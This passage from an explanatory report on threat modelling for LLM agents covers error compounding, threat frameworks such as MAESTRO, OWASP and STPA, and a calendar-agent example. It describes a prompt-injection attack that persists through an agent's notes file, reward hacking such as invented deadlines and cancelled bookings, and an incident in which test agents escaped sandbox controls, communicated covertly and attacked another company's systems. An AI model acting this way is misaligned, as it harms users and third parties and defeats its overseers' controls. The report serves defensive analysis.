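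The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They measured it separately from inherited error by counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total. Larger models were less affected by length but were still vulnerable to errors in their history.

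In the equation, self-conditioning means that the new error depends on the old one. If each step adds e + b x(k) instead of e, then

x(k + 1) = (a + b) x(k) + e

A loop with a = 0.8 would normally keep its error below 5. With b = 0.25, it behaves like the loop in the last row of the table. These values are illustrative because the experiments measured accuracy, not b.

There is good evidence that this effect is avoidable. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that did not reason first, but asking them to check their own answers helped only partly. The reasoning models did not refer back to earlier answers, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that they work out each turn from scratch. That works for adding numbers, but an agent often has to rely on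 earlier steps. The researchers also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent tasks, including web shopping.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a simple written count much more reliably than a running total, but inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the count far more than the work on each item. A developer should therefore have the surrounding program count the steps rather than asking the model to notice when it reaches its limit.

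### Errors that accumulate in a document

Stored files can carry errors forward even if the context doesn't. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to edit real documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes and computer code. The edits came in pairs, with the second meant to undo the first. For example, the model split a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merged the files again. After ten pairs, a perfect editor would have returned the original document. Each edit ran in a fresh session, so errors could pass from one edit to the next only through the document.

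The table shows the percentage of the original content that survived with the three best models. The last column shows what would have survived if every pair had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Expected after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
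| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |

On average, these three models lost or corrupted a quarter of the content. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as few but severe, and as compounding over time. The damage kept accumulating, but more slowly. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.5 points in the first ten edits and 6.4 in the next ten, whereas the losses would keep growing in a loop with *a* above 1. One likely reason for the slowdown is that the averages combine very different fields. Python code survived almost intact with 17 of the 19 models, while other documents deteriorated quickly. The test also repeated some edits once it had used them all, and a repeated edit can't remove content that the model has already lost.

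Tools did not prevent the damage. Laban and colleagues gave four models a simple agent program that could read and write files and run code. The models read two to five times as much input as they did without tools, and their documents ended up 6 points worse on average. The researchers stress that the program was basic, so a better one might have changed the result. If the calendar agent rewrites its whole notes file after every run, it may gradually lose or alter notes unrelated to that run.

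### When is a loop with a model in it stable?

Control engineers have a precise way to say that errors stay within limits. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a September 2026 survey of language models in control systems, use *input-to-state stability*. A system with state x and outside disturbance d has this property if, at every time t,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖d‖ so far)

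The bars denote size. The function β describes the effect of the starting state, which shrinks towards zero as time passes. The function γ describes the effect of the disturbance. It is zero when there is no disturbance, and it grows with the largest disturbance so far. For the loop with a = 0.8, the condition becomes

|x(k)| ≤ 0.8ᵏ |x(0)| + 5 × (largest |e| so far)

An early mistake fades, and the lasting error is at most five times the largest new one. With a = 1.05, the error has no such bound, because even a small constant disturbance makes it grow without limit.

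Du and Chan use this property to describe how a language model might safely take part in control. The model occasionally chooses a setting, such as a thermostat's target temperature, and a conventional controller makes the rapid adjustments. They treat the model's choice as the ideal setting plus an error. The system should stay near its intended state if the controller would be stable with ideal settings, small errors in the setting change the controller's behaviour only slightly, and large errors are sufficiently unlikely. Du and Chan call this a design template, "not a theorem", because designers have to establish these assumptions for each application.

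They also explain why the central assumption is hard to meet. A model can be confident when it is wrong, so nobody can read its error rate from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. They write that the model's error "is not yet a bounded disturbance", and they consider finding a bound on this error the field's most important open problem. They found almost no stability proofs for systems that contain a language model.

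The calendar agent also departs from the template in other ways. Self-conditioning makes the disturbance depend on the state, so the disturbance may grow with the error it causes. Even if a large error is unlikely on any one call, the chance of at least one grows over a long run, just as the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attacks.

There is also no obvious way to measure the size of the error. A colleague's email address may differ from a stranger's by one letter, so a small change in the model's output can have a large effect. Finally, stability concerns errors that fade, but sending an email to the wrong person can't be undone once it arrives. The template becomes more useful if ordinary code limits what the model's choice can do. For instance, if the program blocks any change that moves an event by more than a week, an error in the new date can't exceed a week.

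### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

An agent can also cause harm through *reward hacking*, which means pursuing a measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI recalls a well-known program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled the same spot to collect points. That program learned to do this during training. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described *in-context reward hacking*, in which the feedback an agent reads while working is enough to change its behaviour, without any training.

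*LCO* (2026) restates their definition. Let u be the user's instruction and τₜ the record of actions and results up to step t. Rₕ scores how helpful the record is and Rₛ how safe it is. The agent is reward hacking if

Rₕ(u, τₜ) > Rₕ(u, τ₁) and Rₛ(u, τₜ) < Rₛ(u, τ₁)

so that it becomes more helpful and less safe as it goes on. This can happen through *output refinement*, in which the agent adapts its responses to feedback, or through *policy refinement*, in which it changes its strategy. Suppose the calendar agent's instructions tell it to minimise clashes. When Bob ignores a polite request to move a meeting, it might write a more insistent one that invents a deadline, which is output refinement. It might also discover that cancelled meetings never clash and start cancelling them, which is policy refinement. If it saves this discovery in its notes, the strategy will continue in later runs.

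An early experiment, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), had GPT-3.5 revise essays repeatedly in response to a language model that scored them. The scores rose, but human experts judged that the essays' quality stagnated or fell. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, which suggested that better models might avoid the problem.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *COBALT* (2026) gave models coding tasks with some incorrect tests. The models could change their code but not the tests, so they could pass an incorrect test only by writing an incorrect program. Even the latest models did this a considerable number of times, and training on examples with incorrect feedback reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. This differs from tampering with a test, and the person who wrote the faulty test shares responsibility. For an agent's designer the result is the same, because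 the loop moves the work towards whatever the feedback measures.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes much of the problem in agents to sparse supervision. Checking only the final result leaves the earlier steps unconstrained. If a test of the calendar agent counts only the remaining clashes, the agent gets the same score for deleting a meeting as for moving it.

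### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. During the tests, agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined what the agents did and why.

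OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 took part in the attack. METR judged that its main purpose was to understand the scorer, the program that decided whether an agent had passed, rather than to steal answers. The agents could already produce the expected answers by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

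OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to find solutions online, but also describes agents that continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. It lists reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another as contributing patterns. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent with an impossible task had no acceptable way to finish, and many kept going by increasingly unacceptable means.

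The message board created an outer loop that nobody had designed, because one agent's output became another's input and the messages outlasted the runs that produced them. In one case, an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, then carried on when another agent posted a message telling it to proceed. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent, not an attacker. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. OpenAI had unknowingly erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the service in early July, but the agents soon made a new one.

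The incident is weak evidence about how often ordinary agents would behave this way. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding program it uses for customers could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold.

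METR's judgement about motives rests largely on the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential material, although METR says any other removal important to the conclusions was noted. Both accounts agree that agents intended to be separate worked together and that their own pursuit of a score led to the attack.

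### The agent as a source of harm

A threat model for the calendar agent should therefore list the agent as a source of harm, along with the outsiders who send invitations. This doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent has intentions. Narasimha's threat model already has an entry for harm without an adversary, but an entry is easier to check if it names the circumstances. One such entry could be "The agent can't find a free hour for a meeting, so it cancels another person's booking." An engineer can test that by filling the calendar and watching what the agent does. OpenAI's planned changes address the same circumstance by rewarding models that report a broken task or stop safely.

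The analyst should also check whether runs are isolated from each other. A data flow diagram shows isolation only as a missing arrow, which could mean either that no connection exists or that nobody thought of one. To find out which, the analyst can list everything that one run can change and another can observe.

| Shared item | How one run affects it | How another run is affected |
|---|---|---|
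| Notes file | The agent adds a note before it stops | The program puts the note in the next run's context |
| Event in the user's calendar | The agent changes its title or time | `list_events` returns the new version |
| Meeting with Bob | The user's agent moves it | Bob's agent starts a run |
| Calendar service's request allowance | The agent uses it up | Other agents' calls fail |

The route in the last row carries no text, but it can still trigger retries in an agent unrelated to the original task. An engineer can test the other routes by having one run write an unusual phrase everywhere it can, then searching the contexts of other runs for it. If the phrase doesn't appear, that clears only the routes tested. OpenAI's agents used a service meant to supply software packages, which a list of communication channels could easily have left out.

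## How do threat modelling methods made for agents represent the loop?

Since early 2025, security organisations and researchers have published several threat modelling methods for agents, most of them in response to weaknesses in plain STRIDE. Some change what the analyst draws or traces, while others only add new threat names and leave the diagram as it was.

In the supplier review attack, the leak on Thursday depended on the order of the agent's calls and on a note that persisted from Monday. Repetition would have given the attacker more chances, and a tool added after the review could have opened another route. A method made for agents should therefore represent order, repetition, persistent state and changes to the agent's tools.

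### MAESTRO's seven layers

In February 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a threat modelling method designed by Huang. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers and lists threats for each.

| Layer | In the calendar agent | Threats listed |
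|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | 6 |
| 2. Data operations | The calendar's database and the notes file | 6 |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The agent program and its software libraries | 6 |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers that run the program | 6 |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | 6 |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls and privacy rules, which apply to every layer | 7 |
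| 7. Agent ecosystem | The user, outside senders and Bob's agent | 13 |

The analyst assigns each part of the system to a layer, goes through that layer's list of threats, and then looks for threats that cross layers. The remaining steps are to rank the threats by likelihood and impact, plan defences, and keep monitoring.

In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into the software container that runs an agent (layer 4) and puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2). The model then learns from that data at its next update (layer 1). An analyst who examined each layer separately could miss this sequence. MAESTRO provides only five general headings for cross-layer threats, such as lateral movement and data leakage, and no notation for drawing a sequence, so the analyst has to imagine the sequence first.

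Layers also differ from steps. At every step of the calendar agent's run, the program in layer 3 sends the context to the model in layer 1, so steps 1 and 3 cross the same layers. A list of crossings doesn't show that the email in step 3 contains what the agent read in step 1.

The seven lists have gaps that matter for this agent. None mentions prompt injection by name, and Huang brings it up only in a later example about a chatbot. He defines data poisoning as manipulating training data. No entry describes an agent writing an attacker's rule into its own notes. An analyst could put such a note under "data tampering", but would first have to recognise the danger.

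### Lists that describe the loop

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025; version 1.1, December 2025) is a list of threats and defences built around a reference architecture. The architecture consists of an application with an agent inside it, one or more models, tools, long-term memory and other data sources. OWASP chose not to follow a formal method, reasoning that methods can deter newcomers and that MAESTRO also covers threats unrelated to agents.

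Some of the threat descriptions include features of the loop that the architecture leaves out. OWASP identifies memory and tools as two main routes of attack, and its definition of memory covers earlier steps in a run and earlier runs. It also warns that an agent can chain tools in unexpected ways, for example by retrieving sensitive data with one tool and including it in a reply a user can see. This can happen even when each tool enforces its own restrictions.

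A companion document, OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), applies the list to groups of agents and combines it with MAESTRO's layers. According to Schneider, the guide highlights four factors: unpredictable behaviour, autonomy, agent identity management, and communication between agents. The last factor would lead an analyst to ask about Bob's agent, but to foresee the endless dispute over Bob's meeting, the analyst would also have to ask whether each agent's action can trigger the other's.

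*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) comes closer to describing a loop. Its Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA) groups nine threats into five domains, including one for threats that persist over time. In a *belief loop*, for example, an attacker plants a false exception to a security rule. The agent then classifies an unauthorised login as permitted and records that decision. It later treats this record as evidence that the exception is real, so each repetition strengthens the error.

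ATFAA also covers goals that drift over many sessions and sequences of individually harmless operations that together cause harm. It describes these threats well but gives no procedure for finding them in a particular agent.

A companion framework, SHIELD, matches six defensive strategies to the threats, but matching by name can mislead. Against memory poisoning, Narajala and Narayan recommend integrity verification, which uses cryptographic codes to detect tampering with stored data. On Monday, however, the calendar agent itself wrote the attacker's rule into the notes file by the normal route, so the code would be valid. SHIELD's monitoring strategy takes order into account by learning the usual sequences of tool calls, but Thursday's run used the usual tools in the usual order, and only the list of participants was wrong.

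*ASTRIDE* keeps the data flow diagram and adds a seventh category to STRIDE, labelled A, for attacks specific to agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. It also automates the analysis. Three models that can interpret images each propose threats based on the diagram, and a fourth combines their answers. For the calendar agent, the system might correctly identify context poisoning as a threat to the notes file, but it could not trace the note from Monday to Thursday because the diagram doesn't distinguish one run from another.

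### The OWASP Top 10 applied to the calendar agent

OWASP also publishes a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose entries have codes from ASI01 to ASI10. Applying it to the calendar agent takes little time:

| Risk | What could happen |
|---|---|
| ASI01: Agent Goal Hijack | An event description persuades the agent to send a stranger the week's appointments. |
| ASI02: Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses `send_email`, which it is allowed to use, to disclose them. |
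| ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent uses the user's access rights to carry out an outsider's request. |
| ASI04: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An update to the calendar tool adds malicious instructions to the tool's description. |
| ASI05: Unexpected Code Execution | This does not apply, because the agent has no tool for running code. |
| ASI06: Memory and Context Poisoning | The agent saves the attacker's rule in its notes. |
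| ASI07: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone poses as Bob's agent and moves a meeting. |
| ASI08: Cascading Failures | One unnecessary move causes other people's agents to move more meetings. |
| ASI09: Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The user approves a change because the agent confidently repeats a false claim from an invitation. |
| ASI10: Rogue Agents | The agent cancels other people's bookings to reduce clashes. |

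The list includes a compromised tool and a user who trusts the agent too much, neither of which came up in the STRIDE analysis. It also includes excessive freedom to act, which the AI-specific methods tested by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues missed.

However, the table splits the supplier review attack across four rows (ASI01, ASI02, ASI03 and ASI06). A team could give each row to a different engineer and fix each one partially. The table doesn't show that the attack still works on Thursday, after the user has deleted the invitation.

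### Following the attack through zones

Schneider's method starts with a path. He divides an agent into five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. The analyst lists the ways in which an attacker could introduce content, then follows each through the zones, asking at every point what could go wrong and what would happen if the defences failed. The supplier review attack takes this path:

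input → planning → tools → memory → input → planning → tools

The second "input" is the notes file, which the program loads on Thursday. The path passes through the same zones twice, so it directly shows order and persistent state.

Schneider then turns the most dangerous paths into attack trees. He recommends writing the attacker's goal as a user story, a one-sentence format that software teams use for features. For the calendar agent, it could be: "As an outside organiser, I want the agent to add me to meetings that it moves, so that I can read their details." All four of the following must happen for the attack to succeed:

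1. The attacker's rule reaches the notes file, either through a new invitation or through a revised description of an event that the user has already accepted.
2. The program loads the note in a later run.
3. That run moves a meeting.
4. The agent adds the attacker's address, and the calendar service accepts the change.

The second and third nodes are part of the agent's normal work, so the first and fourth are the best places to intervene. The program could hold back new notes until the user approves them, and could stop the agent from adding participants. Schneider advises at least two independent defences for each important node, because one may fail. In the tree, nothing after the first node requires the invitation, so deleting it on Tuesday won't help.

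The tree represents order and repetition less well. All four conditions belong under one AND node, which doesn't specify their order, so the analyst has to keep the numbered path beside the tree. A probability on a node also has to be given for a stated number of attempts, because an attacker who sends more invitations is more likely to get the rule stored.

Near the end of his method, Schneider checks each type of session for Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. This check can fail when memory connects two sessions. If the developer removes event descriptions from `list_events` on Wednesday, Thursday's run appears to read no untrusted content unless the analyst also counts the notes file as untrusted.

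### Assets and limits in Microsoft's guidance

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) tells teams to begin with what they want to protect. Its list of assets includes private data, users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions. It also tells teams to decide which actions the system must never take. For the calendar agent, one such limit could be "never send event details to someone the user did not invite". This limit applies at every step, so teams can set it without predicting the sequence of steps that would break it.

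Microsoft also treats the point where the program assembles the prompt as a security boundary. The STRIDE diagram of the calendar agent had no boundary there. Adding one would put a check at every step. On Thursday, the note would have to cross that boundary, even though the file is inside the system.

Microsoft's guidance covers accidents as well as attacks. Microsoft ranks risks by impact, instead of following the common practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, because at large scale a one-in-a-million failure can happen thousands of times a day. It uses likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while rare and severe ones may need human review.

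Microsoft's page *Complete AI threat modeling* advises teams to map how the system constructs prompts, uses memory and calls tools, and where a person must approve an action. For agents with tools, it refers teams to OWASP's list. It also lists drawbacks, including slower responses and more work for the people who review logs and approvals.

### Tools that change after the review

A diagram may become inaccurate when a developer gives the agent a new tool. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how to catch this with TITO, a program that scans an agent's code, identifies data flows and sorts threats by MAESTRO layer. Whenever a developer proposes a change, TITO compares the threats before and after it and reports only the new ones. If a developer proposed giving the calendar agent a tool for reading shared documents, TITO would report any new threats before the change took effect.

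Leath and Huang, who describe TITO, say that every tool-using agent they have scanned had critical findings. A rule that blocked all code with a critical finding would block all of these agents, so comparing versions is important. But TITO covers only the first three MAESTRO layers, and it reads code without running it, so it can miss a tool that the agent connects to while running or one that changes on somebody else's server.

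Schneider addresses the second case with an example from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. In a *rug pull*, a tool behaves well until a team approves it and then changes. The program can store a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's description and input format, and check it before every call. If the description changes, the hash no longer matches and the team must approve the tool again. A server that keeps the description and changes only what the tool does will still pass this check, so Schneider also recommends isolating each tool and limiting which credentials and outside addresses it can use.

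### Which features each method represents

| Method | Order | Repetition | Persistent state | Changing tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | In examples of cross-layer attacks | No | As data stores | General advice to keep the analysis current |
| MAESTRO in TITO | As paths through the code | No | As paths into memory | Compares versions of the code |
| OWASP's lists | In descriptions of chained tools | Partly, as cascading failures | As memory poisoning | As a supply chain risk |
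| ASTRIDE | No | No | As context poisoning | Only if someone updates the diagram |
| ATFAA | In descriptions of chained actions | As belief loops | As a domain of threats | No |
| Schneider's scenarios | As a path through zones | Only if the analyst adds it | As a zone on the path | Checks tool descriptions before each call |
| Microsoft's guidance | No | As failures at large scale | At the prompt boundary | Advice to review often |

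The methods cover repetition least well. None of them has the analyst record how many attempts an attacker can make or what limit would stop a loop.

### Tests of the methods

The most substantial test of MAESTRO on a working agent comes from Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, a different paper from Narajala and Narayan's despite the shared title. They built an agent that watches network traffic, looks for attacks and suggests responses. They then identified ten threats, assigned them to layers, and rated each from 1 to 3 for likelihood (P), impact (I) and exploitability (E). The risk score is the product:

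R = P × I × E

Resource exhaustion received the maximum score of 27. Manipulation of the agent's memory and context received 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The formula has the problem Microsoft warns about, because it ranks a frequent nuisance that is easy to exploit (3 × 1 × 3 = 9) above a rare, severe threat that is hard to exploit (1 × 3 × 1 = 3).

Zambare and colleagues carried out two attacks. In one, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second, which slowed the agent's updates. The size of the slowdown is unclear, because the paper reports both a delay that rose from 5–6 seconds to 13 and a normal interval of 7–8 seconds that grew about thirteenfold. In the other, they tampered with the log that served as the agent's memory, which also impaired the agent's performance.

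These tests show that the agent was vulnerable, but they provide little evidence for MAESTRO. Plain STRIDE already has categories for denial of service and tampering with a data store. The researchers compared the agent under attack with its normal operation, but they did not compare the threats that analysts find using MAESTRO with those they find using another method.

The layers were also hard to apply consistently. Two tables in the paper assign different main layers to four of the ten threats. For example, one table puts memory manipulation under foundation models, while the other puts it under agent frameworks. Two teams using MAESTRO might therefore look for a defence against the same threat in different layers.

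The evidence in the ASTRIDE paper does not fully support its claim of significantly better accuracy. The researchers trained the image-reading models on about two-thirds of a set of 1,200 automatically generated records. In the paper's examples, one model found only prompt injection before this training, but afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. But the paper gives no accuracy score and no comparison with human analysts or plain STRIDE. It also reports signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned details of its training examples that may not apply to new diagrams.

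For the other methods, there are only reviews and demonstrations by the people who promote them:

| Method | Evidence | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO in TITO | The developers scanned one example agent and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. | None |
| OWASP's threat list | OWASP worked through four example scenarios. | None |
| ATFAA and SHIELD | Seven security and AI specialists reviewed a draft. | None |
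| Schneider's scenarios | Schneider used the method in his consulting work and published three worked examples. | None |
| Microsoft's guidance | Microsoft reports no evaluation. | None |

Narajala and Narayan describe their work as mainly theoretical and call for tests against real agents. The Cloud Security Alliance has published further demonstrations of MAESTRO on its own website, applying it to products from Google and OpenAI in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* and *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework*.

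Schneider cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues in which users understood attack-defence trees and found them useful. This finding supports the notation, but it doesn't show that people who draw trees find more threats.

### The case for lists and the case for scenarios

Lists are quick to use. MAESTRO's *Quickstart*, from an independent guide based on OWASP's work, allows 30 minutes for a basic threat model, including ten for the main threats. A small team might do that even if it would never hold a series of workshops. A list also reminds people of threats outside their experience, whereas a scenario depends on someone thinking of it. For example, the tree for the calendar agent doesn't include a compromised tool, because it started from an outsider's invitation.

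Lists also let different organisations use the same names for threats. Microsoft's *AI and agents* points to a guide that matches OWASP's Top 10 to defences in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. In May 2026, OWASP published a *crosswalk* that matches each of the ten risks to requirements in AIUC-1, a standard that independent auditors use to certify agents. A developer who has labelled the calendar agent's note as ASI06 can look up the relevant requirements, including one for logging the agent's activity.

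Scenarios better show how small weaknesses combine, and they can justify defences that a standard doesn't require. OWASP found eight gaps in AIUC-1, which Schneider locates mainly at the boundaries between zones. The standard's July 2026 release partly filled several of them. For example, limits on tool calls now apply by default, which would help with the dispute over Bob's meeting. Monitoring for abnormal spending is still missing. Schneider starts from the attack tree and uses the standard to organise the evidence, because a team that starts from the standard could pass an audit and still leave a dangerous path open.

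A team using scenarios can't examine every path, and its choice of paths depends on who takes part. No published experiment has compared lists with scenarios on the same agent. Schneider's method uses both lists and scenarios. He finds attacks by following paths, labels them with OWASP's codes, and then goes through MAESTRO's layers to check for anything he missed. For the calendar agent, a team could spend half an hour on the ten risks and then trace the ones that involve private details, memory or email.

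A team should record the version of any list it uses. AIUC-1 changes every quarter, and Schneider found that the crosswalk cites a requirement the standard has since retired. OWASP updates its documents at different rates. In November 2026, its multi-agent guide was still at version 1.0 from April 2025, while its website listed a second version of another guide, *Securing Agentic Applications*.

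## What does hazard analysis of control loops find in the same agent?

Most of the methods in the previous section begin with an attacker or a named threat. An analyst using them could easily miss a run in which the calendar agent moves a meeting and never tells one of the participants, because nobody attacked the agent and no part of it broke. In STPA, the analyst starts with the outcome, such as a participant arriving at the wrong time, and works back to the commands that could produce it.

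### Accidents without broken parts

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of how accidents happen. Leveson presented an early version of the theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012).

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. To prevent the accident, they break the chain with a safeguard such as thicker metal or a barrier around the tank.

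This explanation works poorly when every part does what its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when Washington State's car ferries came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off them. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, and the ferries' motion triggered it.

STAMP replaces the chain of failures with three concepts. A *safety constraint* is a condition the system must always satisfy, such as a ferry keeping its car deck doors closed when it leaves port. The *control structure* consists of the people and machines that enforce the constraints, along with their commands and feedback. Each controller also has a *process model*, which is its picture of the current state of what it controls, like the thermostat's last reading. An accident happens when the control structure fails to enforce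 a constraint. For instance, the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* wrongly believed that the ferry's doors were closed and ordered it to leave. STAMP treats a broken part as only one of several reasons why a constraint might not hold.

Leveson and Thomas also list the assumptions that justify analysing the parts of a system separately and then combining the results. One is that the parts are not subject to feedback loops, which is false by definition for an agent that acts on feedback.

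### Fault trees, failure modes and deviations

Three older methods of hazard analysis are still in wide use. The table compares their starting points with STPA's.

| Method | Where the analyst starts | A question about the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | An unwanted event, which the analyst traces back to combinations of failures | Which failures could leave Bob unaware that a meeting has moved? |
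| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each component in turn | How could the email service fail, and what would happen then? |
| Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) | Deviations from intended operation, such as no flow through a pipe | What if the calendar service returns no confirmation? |
| STPA | Losses, which the analyst traces back to commands | When would moving a meeting cause harm? |

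A fault tree has the same form as Schneier's attack tree, with failures at the leaves instead of an attacker's actions. All three older methods would probably identify an email outage. They are less suited to identifying the email that tells Bob about the medical appointment, because the email service delivers it correctly and its contents are true. An analyst using FMEA could list the disclosure as a model failure, but would first have to decide that the appointment doesn't belong in the email. STPA's first step is designed to prompt that decision.

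Leveson and Thomas claimed in 2018 that STPA had found all the causes identified by the older methods, and many more, in every comparison up to then. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson is more cautious about comparisons with HAZOP. She writes that very few scientific comparisons exist, that the STPA teams in them are often inexperienced, and that the systems are often very simple.

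In the comparison she considers the most scientific, a HAZOP team analysed a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire that the team had not anticipated. The design did not require a gas supply valve to be shut off when one unit stopped, which contributed to the fire. An STPA team then analysed the same system, using only information from before the plant opened and without knowing about the fire, and identified the causes with less than half as many people and less than half as much time. This is encouraging, but it is one system and one incident, and the account comes from the person who developed STAMP.

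### Step 1: losses and hazards

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to the calendar agent. They list the people with a stake in it, write down what each person values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other participants in an event value timely communication, so another is a delay in hearing about a change. Doshi and colleagues then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. They give two examples:

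- **REQ1:** Emails about an event contain only its essential details, which are the time, location, title and description. They leave out private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- **REQ2:** Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other participants.

Neither requirement mentions an attacker. REQ1 still rules out Monday's email to the organiser of the supplier review, because the user's other appointments are not essential details of the review. But REQ1 allows the agent to copy an event's description into an email. If an outsider planted instructions in the description, the agent could pass them on to other people's agents without violating REQ1.

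Doshi and colleagues then express both requirements as formal rules, but do not draw a control structure for the agent. The hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions below are therefore illustrations that follow Leveson and Thomas's steps.

| Hazard | Resulting loss |
|---|---|
| H-1: An email or shared event contains private details that a reader is not entitled to see. | L-1: A leak of private information |
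| H-2: More than five minutes after a change, a participant still has the wrong details of an event. | L-2: A participant hears about a change too late |
| H-3: An event begins while someone who must attend is booked elsewhere. | L-3: A missed meeting or appointment |

H-2 needs a time limit because participants always have the old details for a moment after a change. A hazard must be a state that the system can avoid while still doing its job. Leveson and Thomas, for example, do not count being in flight as a hazard for an aircraft, even though it could lead to a crash, because an aircraft that never flew would be useless.

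The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H-2 gives the constraint that every participant must have the correct details within five minutes of a change. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. For example, if a participant has the wrong time, the system must detect and correct this. REQ2 does not cover that case, because an agent can satisfy it by sending an email that never arrives.

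### Step 2: the control structure

Leveson and Thomas draw a control structure with authority running from top to bottom. Commands go down and feedback comes up. For the calendar agent, the main loops are:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The agent | Calendar edits, instructions and approvals | The agent's proposals and the calendar |
| Agent | The calendar | `update_event` | `list_events` and confirmations |
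| Agent | What participants know about events | `send_email` | Confirmation that an email went out |
| Agent program | The model's run | Ending the run | The number of steps so far |

The third row differs most from the data flow diagram, where an email to Bob ends at an outside party. In the control loop, the email is a command meant to change what Bob knows, so the analyst has to ask how the agent finds out whether it worked.

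Doshi and colleagues suggest that the agent could negotiate a new time by email, but none of its three tools reads email. Unless Bob's reply appears in the calendar, the agent cannot detect that he has refused. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing a control structure can reveal flaws like this, in which a controller lacks the feedback it needs.

An arrow from one controller to another does not mean that the second obeys. The user may tell the agent never to mention health, and the agent may mention it anyway. Later steps examine such cases. Leveson's diagrams also extend upwards from the operators to managers, regulators and legislatures.

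### Step 3: unsafe control actions

A command can lead to a hazard in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The analyst checks each command for all four and records the circumstances that make it unsafe. The circumstances matter because a command such as moving a meeting is usually harmless. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would not have included a command that was always unsafe.

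| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
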